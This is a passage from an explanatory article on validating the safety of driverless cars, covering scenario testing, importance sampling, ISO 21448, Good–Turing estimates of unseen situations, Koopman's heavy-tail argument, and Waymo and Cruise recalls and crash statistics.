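If a fault is confined to one class and the tester divides the tests equally among $n$ classes, the chosen scenarios do better when that class makes up less than $1/n$ of real driving. The example below uses 100 classes, 10,000 tests and a fault that causes a failure in 1% of the cases within its class. Its figures are expected failures per million real scenarios.

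| | The class is 1 in 10,000 real scenarios | The class is 1 in 10 real scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1 | 1,000 |
| After 10,000 scenarios as they come on the road | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| After 100 chosen tests in each class | 0.37 | 366 |

For the rare class, road testing has a 1% chance of finding the fault and the chosen tests have a 63% chance. For the common class, road testing is almost certain to find it, while the chosen tests miss it 37% of the time because 99% of their effort goes elsewhere. Choosing the wrong method adds nearly 600 times as many failures in the common class as in the rare one.

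The comparison gives both methods the same number of tests, which favors road testing, since a simulated scenario costs far less than the driving needed to meet one by chance. A sensible tester also wouldn't divide the tests equally among the classes of scenario. But giving more tests to the common classes requires knowing which ones are common, so the tester again needs the operational profile.

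### What staged scenarios do better

Testers can use a dummy or a simulator to check whether a car brakes in time when a child runs into the road, rather than waiting for it to happen. They can run the test at any speed and in any light, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails. They can also repeat it exactly, which isn't possible in public traffic. After an update, a developer can rerun last month's tests overnight to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working.

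DGITM gives another reason for testing some scenarios however rarely they occur. Some failures, such as ignoring a police officer's signal, could be enough to disqualify a car even if it seldom meets a police officer, just as a driving examiner does not average a candidate's performance over typical traffic. Including traffic violations in an overall risk figure would also mean accepting a certain probability of breaking the law. The guide therefore recommends a set of mandatory scenarios alongside a total that weights every scenario by frequency and severity. It also suggests publishing separate figures for conditions such as night and rain, because an acceptable average could hide a poor result in one of them.

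A few well-chosen tests can be very useful when someone has graded their difficulty. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used one of Regulation 157's driver models to grade avoidable cut-ins by how hard they are to avoid, and concluded from a test campaign that the grading works. Testers with a small budget can then spread their runs from easy cases to hard ones. This makes the test fairer, but the grades don't measure how often cases of each difficulty occur.

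Defenders can also get a rate from scenario tests by measuring the shares $p_i$ in recorded traffic. The motorway recordings that de Gelder and Op den Camp used contain 2,992 cut-ins among 109,986 vehicles, or one for every 37. In 362 of them, about one for every 300 vehicles, a slower car cut in less than two seconds ahead. With these counts and a failure rate for each class, a developer can calculate the pfs for those six stretches of German motorway. But none of the recordings contains anything close to a collision, so the developer knows the shares best for the harmless classes and has to extrapolate them for the dangerous ones. The sum also leaves out any scenario missing from the list.

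### Hunting for failures, and weighting them

A program can search for dangerous scenarios instead of stepping through a grid. It runs one concrete scenario in a simulator and records how dangerous it was, for instance by the shortest time to collision (how long until the cars would hit each other if both held their course and speed). It then changes the parameters in the direction that increased the danger and runs the scenario again, until the car crashes or the computing budget runs out. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), Anthony Corso of the Stanford Center for AI Safety compares this to a video game in reverse, which the player wins by making the car crash.

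The search can miss crashes that its measure of danger does not register. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's cut-in simulations, one driver model had 538 collisions but only 457 runs in which the time to collision fell below one second. The other car sometimes hit it from the side without having been in front of it, so the measure did not register those crashes. Time to collision alone would not guide a search toward them. Neurohr and colleagues recommend combining several measures for this reason, and ask whether a search that finds one dangerous region will also find others not connected to it.

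Corso notes that for a car in a city, a search can always find some bizarre situation in which it crashes. This shows that the car can fail but gives the developer little information about risk. More useful tools look for the most likely failures or estimate how probable failures are. Of the nine available tools that Corso and colleagues surveyed, only two did more than look for any failure, however unlikely. Confidence does grow the longer a search runs without finding a failure, as Corso also says, but the $3/n$ rule can't be applied to such a run because the search does not draw its scenarios from the operational profile.

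Importance sampling makes it possible to concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate a rate. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution $g$ that makes dangerous ones common, and then gives each failure less weight to the extent that $g$ exaggerated its frequency. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of scenario $x$, and $I(x)$ is 1 when the car fails in it and 0 otherwise, the estimate after $N$ runs is

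$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} I(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{g(x_j)} .$$

Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is severe, and that the car crashes in 1% of severe cut-ins and in no others. Its crash rate is then one per million cut-ins. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes, as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which means simulating about 96 million ordinary cut-ins. If the tester simulates only severe cut-ins and gives each crash a weight of 1/10,000, about 9,600 runs are enough, 10,000 times fewer.

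Testing chosen scenarios reduces the number of runs needed only if the tester has correctly identified where the danger lies. If the car also crashes in one in 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, its true crash rate is eleven times the estimate, and none of the 9,600 runs could have shown it. A cautious tester might use half the runs for ordinary cut-ins, but those 4,800 runs would have less than a 5% chance of producing a crash.

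### From the simulator to the road

Most of these methods need so many runs that only a simulator can supply them, so the results describe a simulated car in simulated traffic. A simulator can reveal only the dangers that its models include. If it doesn't reproduce how low sun dazzles a camera, no search will find the crash that dazzle causes. Engineers waste time on simulated failures that could never happen on the road, but a real danger that never appears in the simulator is still uncorrected when the car enters service.

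Zhao and colleagues propose that a simulator is good enough for estimating risk if, with high confidence, its pfs estimate is within a set tolerance of the estimate from the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of two percentage points, the confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails to meet the required 95%. Doubling the simulated runs raises the confidence only to 91%, because more runs reduce the random error but not the simulator's bias. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) passes.

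This works for near misses because they are common, but serious crashes are too rare. A car that crashes in one scenario per million will almost certainly get through 500 road scenarios without a crash. So will its simulated copy, even if the simulator leaves out whatever would have caused one, so the two estimates would agree at zero. By the $3/n$ rule, the 500 road scenarios rule out only crash rates above 0.6%, which is 6,000 times the rate in question. Even where the rates match, the simulated failures may differ from the real ones. Zhao and colleagues accept these limits. To trust a simulator for rare failures, they would also want evidence that its physical models are appropriate and its developers careful, and they would keep comparing it with road data after the cars are in service.

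## What can be said about dangerous situations that nobody has thought of?

Scenario tests and simulators start from situations that somebody has described. Some accidents come from situations that nobody described, often while every part of the car is working as designed. For example, a camera with no defect can overlook a pedestrian in light haze because the engineers never trained its software on haze. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such hazards. ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, assumes that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and deals with cars that have incomplete specifications or inadequate sensors and algorithms.

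The standard calls such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency, which leads to dangerous behaviour only when a triggering condition, such as the haze, occurs. The standard applies to automation Levels 1 to 5 and includes foreseeable misuse, such as a Level 2 driver who stops watching the road. It excludes cyberattacks, so anyone who applied it to AI agents would have to deal with prompt injection separately. The standard has legal weight for cars. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2023 study from the German Aerospace Center, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues point out that UN Regulation 157 requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and that German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

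### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour. The examples here are illustrative.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it | Area 1: a pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight |
| Unknown | Area 3: light haze hides pedestrians, and nobody has noticed | Area 4: the car would pass a carnival float safely, but nobody has tried |

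Developers are supposed to enlarge Area 1 (known safe scenarios) and shrink Areas 2 (known dangerous ones) and 3 (unknown dangerous ones). When they know a scenario is dangerous, they can improve a sensor, forbid the car to drive in those conditions or have a driver take over, and then test whether the change worked. To find dangerous scenarios they don't know about, they feed the software random inputs, test the whole vehicle in unusual cases and drive long distances on public roads. Whatever they find in Area 3 moves to Area 2, where they can work on it. They also find many harmless scenarios from Area 4 (unknown safe ones).

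*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) explains that a scenario can be unknown in several ways. Engineers may have listed a triggering condition without knowing how the car responds to it, or they may never have thought of the condition. They may also know about two conditions separately, such as dense traffic and partly hidden vehicles, but not their combined effect.

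The standard requires the developer to argue that the car is unlikely enough to meet an unknown scenario that makes it behave dangerously, and that the residual risk (the risk left after all testing and repairs) meets a criterion set beforehand. It does not require Area 3 to be empty, because nobody could show that. If the argument fails, the developer goes back to the design. Monitoring continues after release, because any change to the car or its surroundings can create new unknown scenarios.

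### What the standard leaves open about numbers

Putze and colleagues found that none of the standard's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy requires developers to put a number on risk. Developers may use a qualitative criterion for acceptable risk, although the principles the standard offers for choosing one, such as being at least as safe as existing systems, all require numbers.

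An annex does contain a worked method, which developers are free to ignore. It breaks the tolerable rate of a harm, $A$, into four factors:

$$A = R\,p_1\,p_2\,p_3 .$$

Here $R$ is the rate of some hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason. The other factors are, in order, the probabilities that the behaviour happens where it can do harm, that nobody gets the situation under control, and that an injury of the given severity follows. If society tolerates one injury from needless braking per 100 million km, and each of the three probabilities is one in ten, the car may brake needlessly at most once per 100,000 km. By the $3/n$ rule, a developer can show this at 95% confidence with 300,000 km of driving without needless braking, instead of the 300 million km that counting injuries would require.

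Unlike any list of scenarios, this kind of road test counts every time the car brakes needlessly, whatever the cause, so it includes unknown triggering conditions in proportion to how often they occur. However, the thousandfold saving depends entirely on the three probabilities. The annex treats these as known from field data, but Putze and colleagues object that the probabilities depend on the car. If this car brakes needlessly mostly in dense traffic, another vehicle may be close behind in half of the cases rather than a tenth, and the test has to be five times as long.

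They also object that the annex links each harm to a single hazardous behaviour. In their own example, sheets of ice slide off a truck and hit the automated car behind it. That can happen because the car was following too closely, or because it began to swerve and had to break off when there was a vehicle in the next lane. They therefore add up all the routes to a harm $H$, each consisting of a triggering condition $T$, a behaviour $B$ and a hazardous event $E$:

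$$P(H) \le \sum_{E,B,T} P(T)\,P(B|T)\,P(E|B,T)\,P(H|E,B,T) .$$

The formula is sounder, but it holds only if somebody has identified every route to the harm. The sum omits all of Area 3. Even for the known routes, one factor is hard to obtain. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, checked which of the probabilities in the ice example could come from traffic data, proving grounds or simulation. None of these sources could supply $P(T)$, the chance of meeting a truck with ice on its roof.

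The remaining option is road testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews approaches to shortening the road test that the standard's annex derives for automatic emergency braking. All of them had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. For highly automated cars, the same derivation gives test distances that are too long to drive in practice.

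According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), the standard also uses "performance targets" for components such as a lidar detector without defining the term, and earlier research had not examined whether a detector that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another. ISO is revising the standard, and the second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia.

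### Estimating the chance of something new

A record of the situations testers have met can help them judge how many other kinds they haven't met. If many kinds appear in it only once, there are probably many more that testers have missed, but if almost every kind appears dozens of times, they have probably seen most of them.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing turned this intuition into an estimate, which dates from 1953. If $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a kind not yet seen is about

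$$\hat M_0 = \frac{n_1}{n} .$$

To see why, suppose we take one encounter at random out of the record. Its kind is missing from the rest of the record only if that kind was seen exactly once. The share of such encounters is $n_1/n$, so that is how often an encounter would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

If 40 kinds of situation each appear exactly once in 10,000 test encounters, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a kind missing from the test record is 0.4%. A fleet with a million encounters a day would then meet such situations about 4,000 times a day. The estimate doesn't require listing the possible kinds or guessing how many exist. The method works just as well for kinds of prompt missing from a language model's test set.

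Kinds of situation seen once or twice are hardly better tested than kinds never seen. The same method can estimate how often they will come up. The chance that the next encounter is of a kind seen exactly once so far is about $2n_2/n$, where $n_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice and $n$ is the number of encounters so far. If 25 kinds have been seen twice in 10,000 encounters, that chance is 0.5%. Adding the chance of a kind never seen, nearly 1% of encounters will be of kinds that testers have met at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) builds on this idea by setting a threshold for how many examples of each kind a machine-learning system needs.

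The estimate of 0.4% is fairly accurate. With 40 kinds seen once and 25 seen twice in 10,000 encounters, its typical error is about 0.1 percentage points. The worst case arises when a large share of all encounters are with kinds seen only once. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the mean squared error in that case at about $0.61/n$, which for 10,000 encounters means a typical error of 0.8 points.

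A small Good–Turing estimate can be badly misleading about safety, partly because it counts harmless novelties along with dangerous ones. The 0.4% amounts to 400 failures per million encounters if the car mishandles one in ten of the new kinds it meets, but only 0.4 per million if it mishandles one in 10,000.

Somebody must also decide what counts as a kind. If the only kinds are cars, cyclists and pedestrians, none of them appears just once, so the estimate is zero. If every difference in clothing and light makes a new kind, nearly every encounter is the first of its kind, so the estimate approaches 100%. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a "case" can be anything from a driving situation to a changed patch of pixels.

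The right classification would group situations by how the car's software handles them, which may differ from how people would group them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. A tester who classed those people simply as pedestrians would have thought the category well covered. Combinations of objects cause trouble too. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding one up both involve a person, a pole and a sign, but the car should drive on after stopping for the fixed sign and stay stopped for the worker's.

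Finally, the estimate assumes, as the $3/n$ rule does, that trials are independent and the operational profile is stable. A record made in summer is weak evidence about January, and no past record includes delivery robots that first appear on the pavements next year. New kinds of situation also come in clusters. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, mention Halloween, when strange-looking pedestrians appear all over a city on the same evening. A thousand encounters that night are much weaker evidence than a thousand spread over the year, and a fault they expose can affect many cars before anyone has time to repair it.

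### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

When road testing uncovers a surprise, engineers fix it and continue testing. Koopman has argued since 2018 that this may hardly make the car safer, however long it continues. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, considers a car that initially meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion test miles. How much safer the testing makes the car depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. The table compares Koopman's two cases and adds what a log of the surprises would contain, assuming that all kinds are equally common and that every fix works without causing new faults.

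| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds found | all 100, about ten times each | about 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | almost certainly none left | 1.01 million miles |

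In both cases the engineers see about a thousand surprises and fix everything they see. In one they end up with a safe car, while in the other they have removed 1% of the danger. If there are $K$ kinds, each occurring at a rate $r$ per mile, the expected rate of surprises after $T$ miles of driving and fixing is

$$K r\, e^{-rT} .$$

With 100,000 kinds, halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles. A thousand cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 300 years to cover that distance.

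This is what statisticians call a heavy tail, in which events that are each very rare make up a large part of the total. The "5,000-year bugs" in IBM's software were a mild case, since one common bug could still account for most of the failures. Reality probably lies between Koopman's two examples. If half of the surprises come from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones, a billion miles of driving and fixing doubles the average distance between surprises to about two million miles, and then progress nearly stops. A developer who extrapolated from the early improvement would greatly overestimate later progress.

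The argument is sound if surprises are as numerous and as rare as in the second case. Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides, and the numbers are assumptions rather than measurements. But a developer can find out which case applies by applying the Good–Turing estimate to the log of surprises. It estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind from the share of logged surprises whose kind has appeared only once. With 100 kinds, practically none appears only once by the end of the test, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind seen only once, so the estimate is 99%. This works only if the developer keeps logging each kind of surprise after fixing it, because otherwise every kind will seem to have occurred only once.

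The calculation also assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of dangerous situation. That is too pessimistic when a fix also works in similar situations. If the thousand fixes in the second case each dealt with 50 kinds, they would halve the danger. The assumption is too optimistic when retraining fails, as Koopman says it did with Waymo's cars and school buses, or when it damages something that used to work. A machine-learning fix can turn out either way, and the engineers can't tell which from the change itself.

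### Can a car cope with what it has never met?

People also meet things on the road that they have never seen before, and they usually manage. A car might do the same, because its general abilities are good enough or because it notices that something is odd and stops. If so, a heavy tail of strange situations need not lead to a heavy tail of accidents. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up in development. Koopman, Kane and Black accept this too, since they don't count a rare combination as an edge case if the car handles it without special design work.

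General competence helps far more than fixing surprises one at a time. If the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise learned to handle 99% of them unaided, including those that nobody had found, it would go 100 million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. This seems achievable for solid obstacles, because a car that brakes for anything large in its path doesn't need to distinguish a sofa from a fallen statue. Koopman's 2018 slides propose a related safeguard, in which a simple, conventionally verified program checks the plans of a more complex one. But such a checker relies on sensor data, and the slides have only question marks for perception. The checker also wouldn't help with the worker's stop sign, where the car has to understand what the person is doing.

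Stopping safely requires less understanding, but the car must first notice that it is out of its depth. Koopman considers this a huge technical challenge because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly these situations. Suppose that a car recognises a share $d$ of the new situations it meets and stops, that stopping causes harm with probability $s$, and that carrying on unawares causes harm with probability $h$. The chance of harm in a new situation is then

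$$(1-d)\,h + d\,s .$$

With $h$ at 1%, $s$ at 0.1% and $d$ at 90%, the chance is 0.19%, about a fifth of what it would be without detection. The stops account for nearly half of that 0.19%. Raising $d$ to 99% lowers the chance only to 0.11%, so beyond a certain point developers gain more by making the stops safer than by improving detection.

Stopping is also more dangerous when many cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled and blocked traffic across the city, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Each car may have chosen a reasonable response, but a value of $s$ measured on single cars would not have predicted how the blocked traffic would affect an ambulance, for example.

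Koopman takes the robotaxi companies' use of remote assistance as an admission that training will not solve the problem of edge cases, and expects the problem to stay unsolved for the foreseeable future. Remote assistance does show that the cars cannot yet resolve every new situation alone, but not that they are unsafe in those situations, because a car that detects a problem and waits for advice may be doing the right thing. The dangerous situations are those in which a car needs help but does not request it.

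The best evidence of how a car handles new kinds of situations is how it behaves the first time it meets each kind, before engineers can train it on that kind. Among the 10,000 encounters in the earlier example, the 40 one-offs are the closest stand-ins for the kinds still unseen. If the car handled all 40 well, the $3/n$ rule bounds its failure rate on such kinds at 7.5%. Since 0.4% of future encounters will be of unseen kinds, failures in them should occur at most 300 times per million encounters. But sorting ordinary driving into kinds does not make it stronger evidence about rare failures, because 10,000 encounters without a failure would have given the same bound directly: $\frac{40}{10{,}000}\times\frac{3}{40}=\frac{3}{10{,}000}$.

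A developer can stage new situations on purpose by leaving whole categories out of the training data, such as horse-drawn carriages or people on stilts, and then testing the car on them. If the car handles 3,000 such categories without a failure, the bound on its failure rate for new kinds falls to 0.1%, and the bound on failures in unseen kinds falls to 4 per million encounters. Ordinary driving would need 750,000 encounters without a failure to support the same bound of 4 per million. The tests should also record whether the car recognised each situation as unfamiliar, since a car that passed by luck will sometimes fail.

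Somebody has to think of the 3,000 categories, and these may be easier for the car than situations nobody has thought of. Developers can partly check this by comparing the staged tests with real first encounters on the road. If the car fails in one of 40 real encounters and in none of 3,000 staged ones, the staged ones were probably too easy, and the figure of 4 per million should not go into the safety argument.

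## What did driverless cars do on the road that validation had not caught?

Any list of American driving scenarios should have a stopped school bus near the top. While children get on or off, the bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past buses that were signaling this way. By then, Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles.

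### How an update sent cars past school buses

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the behaviour began after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. An older feature keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the feature made the car drive on to clear the path. Waymo says the feature had never had this effect before the release, which it deployed broadly in mid-September.

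The first known case dates from 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found this case by monitoring its fleet. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and along its whole left side, close to children getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA said the fleet drove about two million miles a week and inferred that similar incidents had very likely happened already.

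Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in cases of its cars passing stopped school buses. On 30 October 2025 the company decided not to wait for its next regular software release, and between 5 and 17 November it installed a fix on every affected car. A week later the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

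The situation was foreseeable. A software change created the danger, so a car running the previous version could have legitimately passed every school-bus test. The fault resembles cases where engineers know two triggering conditions separately but not their combined effect, except that here both conditions were parts of the software.

Waymo's report does not explain why the tests before release missed the fault, but it may have been too rare to show up in them. In January the company's chief safety officer said that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If that means 3,000, the 12 citations come to about one per 1,800 encounters. The true rate of illegal passes was probably higher, since not every one leads to a citation. But even at ten times the citation rate, a tester who put the car through 100 ordinary encounters would have had a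 57% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A staged test would have found the fault more reliably, provided it reproduced whatever led the software to calculate that the car was blocking somebody.

### How many violations came after the fix?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It said it did so because most of the incidents identified in its first investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. The size of the majority is unknown because the total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the full filing.

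The 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles in Austin, Texas, all happened before Waymo finished installing its software fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November. Austin ISD, the school district, complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about its updates. Waymo was still installing the fix when those five happened, so some of the cars may have had the old software. Press accounts can mislead readers about this timing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports that most violations followed the fix and then gives counts of 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta,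 so a reader could easily conclude that most of the 19 came after it.

The later violations are better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports one on 1 December, and Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* adds three later that month and one on 12 January. These five bring the total to 24, the number the district confirmed in mid-January according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, though Education Week gives 23. The NTSB mentions another on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March.

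Austin therefore had 19 known violations before Waymo completed the fix and at least seven afterwards. The rate fell from about 1.5 to about 0.4 a week, measured from the fix to 25 March and including holidays. The fix, or the updates that followed it, seems to have reduced violations considerably without ending them.

NHTSA's majority after the fix cannot come from these counts. The agency had asked Waymo for complaints and field reports from the whole country as well as citations, and these may explain the difference. The rate could still have fallen after the fix, even with a majority coming then, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and June 2026.

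The recall also did not account for all the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the faulty behaviour, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not attributed to it. If those had other causes, fixing this fault could not have prevented every violation.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If that is right, it is unlikely to be luck, because at the winter rate Austin alone would have had seven or eight more violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and the opening of the query. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Austin's district has had cameras on all its buses since 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, whereas a district without cameras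 would issue few citations however the cars behaved.

### The car that stopped and asked

In the violation of 12 January, a human remote assistant made the decisive error. At about 7:55 that morning, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and both stop arms out, according to the NTSB. The software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed it, four of them before the assistant answered. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

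In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what role remote assistance played at stopped school buses and what criteria the software or an assistant used to decide that a car could proceed. The regulator had therefore foreseen that remote assistance might matter in this situation, but whether Waymo had tested its assistants on it is not public.

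Testing the software alone cannot catch this kind of failure, because the assistants' mistakes add to the car's own. If cars asked assistants about one bus in 20, and assistants answered one question in 200 wrongly in the dangerous direction, the fleet would illegally pass one bus in 4,000, or about three a month at 3,000 encounters a week. A developer can measure the assistants' error rate before release by giving them realistic questions at a realistic workload. It can also require a second opinion only for "no" answers, because a wrong "no" can send the car past children, while a wrong "yes" delays the passengers.

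Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. When Waymo's count stood at 19, Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, so Waymo accounted for less than 0.3% of them. Whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers depends on the cars' share of encounters with stopped buses, a figure NHTSA also requested.

### Closed freeways, flooded lanes and a pedestrian under the car

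In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June, and returned cars to the freeways from 25 June.

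Waymo must have foreseen roadworks, since anyone designing a car for freeways knows about them, and tested for them too little or too narrowly. No single update seems to be at fault, because the recall covers software going back to March 2022. The measures taken after the Phoenix events did not prevent the Bay Area ones, in which cars entered a closure by a different route. This is the pessimistic case in Koopman's argument about surprises, where a repair fixes one kind of dangerous situation but leaves similar ones.

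Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zone, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software put clearing the way ahead of standing still. Each rule makes sense alone, so a tester who checks one rule at a time will miss the conflict. Software with 50 such rules has 1,225 pairs that might conflict, before counting variations in traffic.

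The events also came in clusters, with thirteen cars making these mistakes on only three days. Only some human drivers will misread a badly marked closure, but Waymo's cars share their software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next may well do the same. For estimating a failure rate, the thirteen events count as closer to three independent ones.

Another recall, in May 2026, also concerned a hazard that the engineers had foreseen. On faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and slow down, but fail to stop, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

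The case with the worst outcome for a person is older and involved Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over out of traffic, as it was designed to do after a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

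This case comes closest to an unforeseen situation. Cruise had planned for collisions and for pulling over afterwards, but evidently not for the car misreading a collision while somebody was trapped underneath. Moving out of traffic is usually safer after a crash, but it can occasionally be disastrous. Developers must test a car's fallback safe stop in the conditions a crash creates, when sensors may be damaged or a person may be out of their view.

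### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo's cars nevertheless have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its human benchmark, over more than 220 million driverless miles to March 2026. Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from the published percentages and differences.

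| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense districts. Waymo's own crash count includes crashes in which another vehicle or person touched the Waymo car, whoever was at fault, unless the car was legally parked.

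Some of these choices favor Waymo and others favor the human drivers. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for reported injuries to compensate. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's own count of serious-injury crashes may be too low, because it includes a crash only once a police report confirms the severity, and lists the case as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication. The count is now three, so one late report confirming a serious injury would raise it by a third, and two would still leave a reduction of 91%.

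The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it cannot show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. It also includes older cars, but their age seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

Critics raise three other objections, which Quartz summarises from the *Los Angeles Times*. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, severe crashes are few, and most of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The restriction to mapped roads limits where the result applies, but the cars may still be safer on those roads. The small number of severe crashes matters less than it seems to, because three crashes where human drivers would have had 58 are compatible, at 95% confidence,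 with a true reduction of 85% to 99%.

The third objection is partly right, because Waymo chose the benchmark. But federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and it publishes enough data for outsiders to redo the calculation. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation institute, whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency of the results across cities counts in their favour.

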